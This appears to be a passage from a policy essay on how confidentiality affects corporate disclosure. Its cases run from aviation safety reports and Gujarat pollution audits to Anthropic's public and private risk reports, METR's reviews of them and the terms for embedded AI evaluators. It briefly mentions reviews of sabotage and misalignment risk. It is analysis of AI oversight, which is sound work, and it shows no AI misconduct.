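Political scientists are more directly interested in how publicity changes firms' arguments. In *Backstage behaviour?*, Naurin (2007) sets out two rival theories. According to deliberative democratic theory, publicity has a civilising effect, because people arguing in public must appeal to the public's interests and not just their own. Negotiation theory predicts that publicity makes problems harder to solve and drives the two sides further apart. For example, a company that has publicly called a rule unworkable may be embarrassed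 to accept a compromise.

In his book *Deliberation behind closed doors*, Naurin tested whether publicity has a civilising effect on business lobbyists. He interviewed lobbying consultants in Brussels and Stockholm about hypothetical scenarios and compared their answers with previously confidential lobbying letters. He concluded that the good effect of publicity seems to be overrated. Even behind closed doors, lobbyists had to adapt to what their listeners considered a proper argument.

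Making public-spirited arguments in private makes sense if the lobbyist wants to persuade an official who is supposed to serve the public. "This rule would reduce our profits" is a poor argument in a private letter too, so the lobbyist writes about jobs, prices or safety. An official who keeps submissions confidential therefore shouldn't expect firms to become openly selfish or to drop their public-spirited arguments.

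But Naurin studied what kinds of argument lobbyists used, not whether the arguments were true. The battery maker could claim in public and in private that a rule would destroy 5,000 jobs, and be wrong both times. The interviews also have a weakness, since a researcher can't check whether a consultant would lobby the way he says he would. The letters are better evidence because their writers were trying to influence real decisions.

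### Confidential reports in aviation

Aviation regulators have gone furthest in using confidentiality to obtain admissions. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly at that point in the approach. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the TWA crew.

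The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, began inviting reports of such mistakes in 1975 and promised limited immunity from punishment. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA therefore handed the collection of reports to the space agency NASA, which can't punish pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System works as follows:

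1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends in a report with a name and contact details.
2. NASA's analysts read it, and may call the reporter to ask for more.
3. They remove the identifying details and return the slip with the reporter's name on it, which serves as proof of having reported.
4. They warn the FAA and others about urgent hazards, and add anonymous reports to a public database.

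Because the reports are anonymous, the FAA can't tell from them who to punish. Its rules also bar it from using them for enforcement, unless they concern accidents or crimes. Immunity matters when the FAA learns of a mistake from someone else, such as a controller. The FAA can still record a violation, but it waives the penalty if the mistake was not deliberate and involved no crime or accident, and if the person reported it within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years.

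Aviation workers have sent in about two million reports. The reports are good for finding hazards, but NASA warns that they can't show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary. A pilot who suspects that a controller noticed his mistake also has more reason to report it than one who thinks nobody saw.

This success may not carry over to firms, for two reasons. The reporters are mostly individuals describing honest mistakes that earned them nothing, whereas a firm may be making money from what it would have to admit. Removing the name from a report also protects one pilot among many thousands much better than it protects one of five battery makers, whose products an expert could easily recognise.

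The FAA does offer airlines a comparable bargain, through a programme in which a company that promptly reports its own violation and corrects it can avoid a fine. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines used this programme to report that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. It then kept flying some of them, with an FAA supervisor's agreement, for several days before inspecting them. The case became a public scandal in 2008, after two FAA inspectors took their concerns to Congress. The FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million.

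The offer of leniency got Southwest to tell the FAA, its regulator, about the missed inspections. But passengers didn't know, and nobody outside could press the airline or the FAA to ground the aircraft. Confidentiality can get a regulator better information while reducing the pressure on it to act.

### The two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 report

The most direct way to measure the effect of publication would be to compare what a firm writes for the public with what it writes for a trusted reader, on the same question and at the same time. The oil companies Coleman studied wrote their comments and annual reports months apart and for different purposes. A closer match comes from Anthropic, which publishes periodic reports on the risks from its models and also gave the evaluator METR a private version of the August 2026 edition.

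*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the public and private versions of a section on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

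METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators showed a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought it would have been more informative to describe this as roughly two than as less than two.

The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a warning sign. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company counts progress as dramatically accelerated only if it observes or expects its models' capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. AI's automation of that research must also be a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not work on its investigation of Anthropic.

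In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. This doesn't contradict the August report, because the company's models and forecasts could have changed in the three months between them.

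Anthropic's public statement may well have been true. Its best guess was a factor below two, and it thought the real figure was probably lower still. METR's later estimates, for October, are also consistent with that claim. METR thought Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone had raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8.

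But the public wording was less candid than the private wording. These measures are too rough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, yet Anthropic presented a near tie as a plain "not yet", which a reader could reasonably have taken to mean 1.3. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), published on the day of the report, reported that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Its readers had no way of knowing that Anthropic considered a doubling plausible.

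Commercial secrecy is a poor explanation for this difference, because competitors would have learned hardly anything more from "roughly two" than from "less than two". Anthropic may have wanted to avoid announcing that it was close to its own threshold, or someone may have shortened a careful paragraph without thinking about what it lost. The two texts are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

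### How much weight the comparison can bear

Anthropic wrote the report on its own initiative, not in answer to a question from a consultation or hearing, so the comparison shows what the company did when it chose to publish. A firm answering a regulator that might act on the reply could be more careful or more evasive.

Anthropic also gave METR the document that exposed the gap. Outsiders could not have found such a gap at a company that showed them nothing, but that would be no reason to judge that company more honest.

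The public report contained much worse news than a nearly twofold speed-up. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes Anthropic's admission that, from May 2025 to April 2026, it had not checked contractors' conversations with the filters meant to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. In the public report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (ones whose aims differ from those their developers intended) from very low to low. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that Anthropic had revealed a lot of new information it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. He added the condition that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst.

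METR's reviews of Anthropic's other risk reporting are mixed. The table shows what METR found when it had access to nonpublic material.

| Document | What METR found |
|---|---|
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | The evidence was generally clearly represented |
| Risk report, February 2026, section on automated research | Anthropic's summary of a staff survey counted one missing answer as a negative one |
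| Risk report, August 2026, section on automated research | "Roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two" |

The favourable verdict comes from METR (2026), whose staff read an unredacted version of the sabotage report. METR (2026) also thought that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, though it agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. The survey is a simple case of an outside reader catching an error. In the updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR assumed that Anthropic would correct the survey summary.

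These are a few documents from one company, and the August comparison depends on a single sentence. It shows that an AI company can be more open about its uncertainty in private than in public, but not how often this happens. There is no similar comparison for Anthropic's competitors.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

On the same day as its review of the August report, METR published a longer study of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at the company for more than eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They had access to far more information than the public, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information from what they published.

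According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Brinsa recounts that METR said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

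Readers can examine the part of the case that rests on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do. METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding unpublished results from recent internal models raised the main estimate only modestly, from about 1.7 to 1.9 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). But METR's overall judgment also relied on evidence that outsiders cannot evaluate.

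Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. If it has found ways to train models faster, publishing the details would help its competitors do the same, and people who worry about the speed of AI progress might not want that either. As with security details, the public can't tell whether Anthropic also used this reason to withhold results that were only embarrassing. METR's staff could tell, since they had read the evidence, and they recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

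Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. He is probably right that some were necessary. If METR had insisted on publishing everything, Anthropic would have had good reason to show it less, and METR might have known little more than the public did.

Firms sometimes redact less than this, though. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal version of the August report when they assessed another part of it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The subject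 may explain the difference, because evidence about how to speed up research is worth more to a competitor than most evidence about misbehaving models.

In late November a committee of Britain's House of Commons asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive. She refused to give the committee the information or the unredacted report, and did not say whether its members could read them in confidence. She accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. White was open about what was missing and why. The committee has METR's conclusions and Anthropic's statement that it broadly agrees with them, but it can't check the evidence behind either.

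## Question design and outside checking

A legislator who can't see a company's evidence can get a better answer by asking a question that leaves less room for evasion, or by having someone with access check the reply.

### Rewriting a vague question

Suppose she asks an AI company, "How do you ensure safety?" It can reply that safety guides everything it does, that it tests its models rigorously and that it works with outside experts. Almost any AI company could say this, and nobody could show it was false. The table rewrites the question in seven steps. The middle column, read from top to bottom, is the finished question.

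| Step | Wording | What becomes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one subject | Before release, which tests did you run of whether your models could help someone make a biological weapon? | Answering about values, or about some other risk |
| Define the terms | "Release" means the first day anyone outside the company could use the model. A "test" has a written method and a recorded result. | Counting an informal trial as a test |
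| Set a date | Answer for every model released from January 1 to November 30, 2026, and date each test. | Describing only the best-tested model |
| Ask for a number and a document | Give each result and the result that would have stopped the release. Attach the test report, in confidence if necessary. | Calling the results "satisfactory" |
| Name an officer | Name the officer who has checked this answer and is responsible for it. | Claiming that nobody knew the whole picture |
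| Allow "not known" | Where you can't answer, write "not tested", "not known" or "known but withheld", and say why. | Leaving a blank that could mean any of these |
| Require corrections | If you find that any part was wrong or incomplete, send a correction within 14 days. | Sitting on an error |

The officer's main job is to check with staff before signing. One team at TikTok noticed problems with the figures sent to Ofcom, but the company didn't tell the regulator until three weeks later. The "not tested" option deals with the case Dye analysed, in which a firm withholds bad news and looks the same as a firm with no news. A company that ran a test and writes "not tested" has told a lie that a former employee could expose.

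Researchers asked OpenAI how it had acquired the data for its o3 and o4-mini models. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the company listed information from the public internet, its partners, and its users and human trainers. The researchers gave this answer no points. They also ask any company that crawls the web to name its crawler and explain how websites can opt out. Anyone who runs a website can compare that answer with their own visitor logs.

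Officials can also invite vagueness by asking several things at once, because a respondent can write at length about the easiest part and seem to have answered everything. One item in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a version of the G7 questionnaire, asks what measures of risk an organisation uses and with what caveats, whether a wide range of people can report incidents, and whether it rewards those who do. One organisation's answer opens with the kinds of measure it uses, such as the frequency of flagged outputs, but gives no values.

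A precise question can also let a company leave out important information. The company can answer the question in the table perfectly without mentioning a cyberattack test that went badly, because nobody asked about it. It therefore helps to add an open question at the end, such as "What else do you know that would change how a reasonable official reads these answers?" If a company writes "nothing" and a bad result comes out later, it will find it hard to explain why it left the result out.

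Good wording cannot force a company to answer a question. The AI Safety Index survey asked what testing each company required before wide internal use of a model, and OpenAI replied with two paragraphs without naming a test. Still, a specific question makes such gaps much easier to see.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have put 100 questions about openness to the developers of foundation models, the large models on which other AI products depend. The questions, called indicators, are worth one point each and cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself and its use. The researchers have changed how they collect the answers, so their index is a rough test of different ways of asking. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes all three editions.

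| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Source of the answers | Researchers searched public material, then let companies object | Companies sent in reports | Seven companies sent reports; researchers searched for the other six |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | Revised 100 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

The strongest evidence that asking helps comes from *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), for which researchers contacted 19 developers and received reports from 14. On average, a company made new information public on 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and every company scored in both years of the index published something new. Several revealed for the first time how much computing they had used to train their main models.

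Several other companies made clear that they didn't use human labour to create training data. Companies rarely announce what they don't do, so a researcher searching their websites can't tell whether a practice doesn't exist or the company is keeping quiet about it. A one-sentence reply to a direct question can settle this.

The 21-point rise in the average score in 2024 and the 17-point fall in 2025 do not measure changes in transparency alone. The 2023 scores depended on what researchers could find, while in 2024 companies could point to information the researchers had missed, so some of the rise probably reflects a better search. The group of companies also changed each year. Two newcomers in 2025, xAI and Midjourney, scored only 14 each, and without them that year's average would have been about 46. The researchers also replaced or rewrote many of the indicators in 2025, so a company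 could lose points without withholding anything it had published before.

Missing reports don't explain the fall in scores either. Mistral and Anthropic both sent a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and Mistral's score fell by 37 points while Anthropic's fell by five. Meta did send a report in 2025, and its score still fell by 29 points. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher than those that didn't, but companies with more to show may be more willing to write one.

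Comparing a company's answers to a single question across years is safer than comparing its total scores. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. That is a real decline in disclosure, even though the company's total score was far higher in 2025 than in 2023. An answer that earns a point may still be false, because the index measures whether companies disclose information and doesn't audit it.

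### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

A bad questionnaire can mislead even a company that is willing to share its evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. In a review that it completed in late April, METR found several problems:

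- The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 49%.
- The survey's title named the risk level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and one heading mentioned capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this might make staff somewhat more likely to give reassuring answers.
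- Five people first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.
- One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

The third problem may have mattered more than it seems. If five of the 16 people could misread the question in one direction, some of the other eleven may have misread it in the other, but nobody asked them. A company that rechecks only the unwelcome answers can correct only the mistakes that count against it. METR rated this as a minor issue because it had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though METR saw only summaries of the conversations.

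The sample was also small. Even if the 15 respondents had been a random sample of Anthropic's staff, and all had sincerely chosen the lowest option from the start, as many as 18% of staff could still have disagreed with them. METR considered the small sample a minor problem and the coarse scale a significant one. It also doubted that staff could judge such things accurately, because people in its own experiments had misjudged how much AI affected their work.

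None of this looks like concealment. Anthropic had mentioned the five original answers in the model's system card and gave METR the survey questions. METR could find the miscounted answer only because Anthropic had supplied the details.

METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review on April 27. The second assumed that Anthropic would revise the public report to state that one person had never directly answered and to add the word "modest", which the survey had used to describe the software improvements. METR said it expected changes like these, and recommended that people read the original review. Rewording the report could correct the count, but Anthropic would have to ask staff again to find out whether they meant 1% or 49%. METR suggested offering an answer below 1% or letting people write any percentage.

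### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

METR's review depended on an outsider willing to criticise the company that had given it access. A large experiment in India tested what makes outside checkers willing to criticise the companies they check.

Since 1996 the most polluting plants in the state of Gujarat have had to send the regulator a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant chooses and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year to take measurements. An auditor who filed a false report could lose its licence. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, and a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely read them.

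Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for two years. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
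3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would repeat.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old rules. This showed how auditors behaved when they had no reason to expect a check. The table gives the results for suspended particles, an important air pollutant. "Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

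| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the particle limit, but repeat readings showed that 59% exceeded it. Auditors seem to have been inventing numbers low enough to pass but not so low that they would attract attention.

Across all the pollutants, 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed that a plant met the standard. The new rules cut this by 80%, to around 5%. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. So the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

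About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Plants had good reason to worry about an accurate report, because Gujarat's regulator keeps its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit and had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment.

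The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support each other. Repeat checks alone would be weak if plants could still choose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. Random assignment alone would also fall short if the fee were too low to cover a proper audit. About 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year under either set of rules, so even honest audits did not cover every plant.

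### Who chooses, pays and edits the evaluators of AI companies

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both began to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and the nonprofit research lab Transluce as assessors. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic and Transluce's terms at OpenAI with the two systems in Gujarat.

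| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker? | The plant | Researchers, at random | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | METR takes no payment | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Who may redact? | Auditor files a standard form | Auditor files a standard form | Anthropic, in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information |
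| Who may publish? | Report goes to the plant and the regulator | Report goes to the plant and the regulator | METR, and Anthropic can't veto it | Transluce, but no results about models used only inside OpenAI |

The Anthropic terms in the last two rows come from the company's announcement, as quoted in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). The categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. The OpenAI terms come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

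Both nonprofits have less of a financial conflict of interest than Gujarat's old auditors, who depended on fees from the plants they measured. But the company still decides who gets access, so even an evaluator that takes no fee might soften a finding to be invited back. METR's experience at Anthropic gives some reassurance, though it is only one case. METR criticised the February risk report in April and got much deeper access in October.

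Anthropic's terms also improved over those months. It could have vetoed the April review, but it neither vetoed nor redacted it. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reported on October 13 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they were worried about trade secrets. Two days later, Anthropic announced that it had given up its veto over METR. METR's heavily redacted November study was subject to broader redaction rights than the October terms allow, so METR's first reports under those terms should show how much difference the narrower categories make.

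OpenAI's terms are stricter. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR judged in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests, and OpenAI decides whether they can see more. Apollo Research has a team of six at the company for four months, also with limited access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

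Both evaluators kept the right to describe the limits on their work. Transluce says it will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. This is a useful safeguard because readers of a Transluce report can at least tell where evidence is missing, much as they could from the "known but withheld" answer in the rewritten question.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is a bigger problem. Transluce will have access to at least one internal model, and a company's unreleased models may well be its most capable. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company but is not a regulator. In Gujarat, the readings went to a regulator that could close plants, which is probably why the plants cut their pollution.

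Financial independence is a greater concern with commercial evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. It is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges in the same announcement that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluators. A firm investing that much alongside a client has more to lose from a hostile report than METR does, though Accenture may still do excellent work.

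Governments could copy parts of the Gujarat design. AI companies could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the evaluators. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. Only a few organisations can assess frontier models, and they specialise in different risks.

Transluce's published terms also include nothing like the repeat smoke readings. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment. Judgments about whether a model is dangerous are harder to check this way, because two careful evaluators can disagree. A second evaluator could still easily rerun a random fifth of the tests or recount the answers to a staff survey.

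### Attaching what the company told investors

Sending evaluators into a company takes months. Attaching the relevant extracts from investor reports, as Coleman suggests companies do, would take almost no work, since listed companies have already written and published them. The official would not have to search through hundreds of pages, and the company would know before writing its comment that somebody will compare it with the extracts.

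A company's failure to mention a rule to investors can be informative if the cost it claims to regulators is large enough. Suppose the battery maker tells the safety agency that a fix will cost $20 a cell, or $200 million for 10 million cells, and its annual profit is $300 million. Investors would want to know about a cost that could take two thirds of the profit. If the company's annual report doesn't mention the rule, Coleman's argument about such mismatches implies that it is either exaggerating to the regulator or failing to warn its investors. If the fix costs $2 a cell, as the company's engineers expect, the total is $20 million, and the company could more reasonably leave it out. The agency can't be sure which explanation is right, but it can ask the company about the specific mismatch.

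The request should therefore require companies to say so if they have told investors nothing. It could read, "Attach everything you have told investors about the cost of this rule in the past two years, or state that you have told them nothing." It should also let companies explain apparent inconsistencies, because Shell's comment and its annual report described different parts of its business and could both have been true. The duty to correct matters too, because a company often files its next annual report after the consultation has closed.

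The method may become less useful as companies get used to it. Coleman advises their lawyers to make the two sets of statements consistent. A company could do this by giving the regulator a more honest forecast or by adding a vague warning about regulation to its annual report. Adding the warning is easier, and it would leave agencies with matching documents that reveal very little.

Comparing a company's answer with its public filings works best for cost forecasts from listed companies that want regulators to be alarmed and investors to be calm. It is a weaker check on AI companies' claims about risk or future progress, because a bold forecast can please both audiences. A privately owned developer may also have no public filing to attach. A regulator with the legal power could instead demand the developer's presentations to investors and lenders, but the company would probably ask to keep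 those confidential, and then only the regulator could make the comparison.
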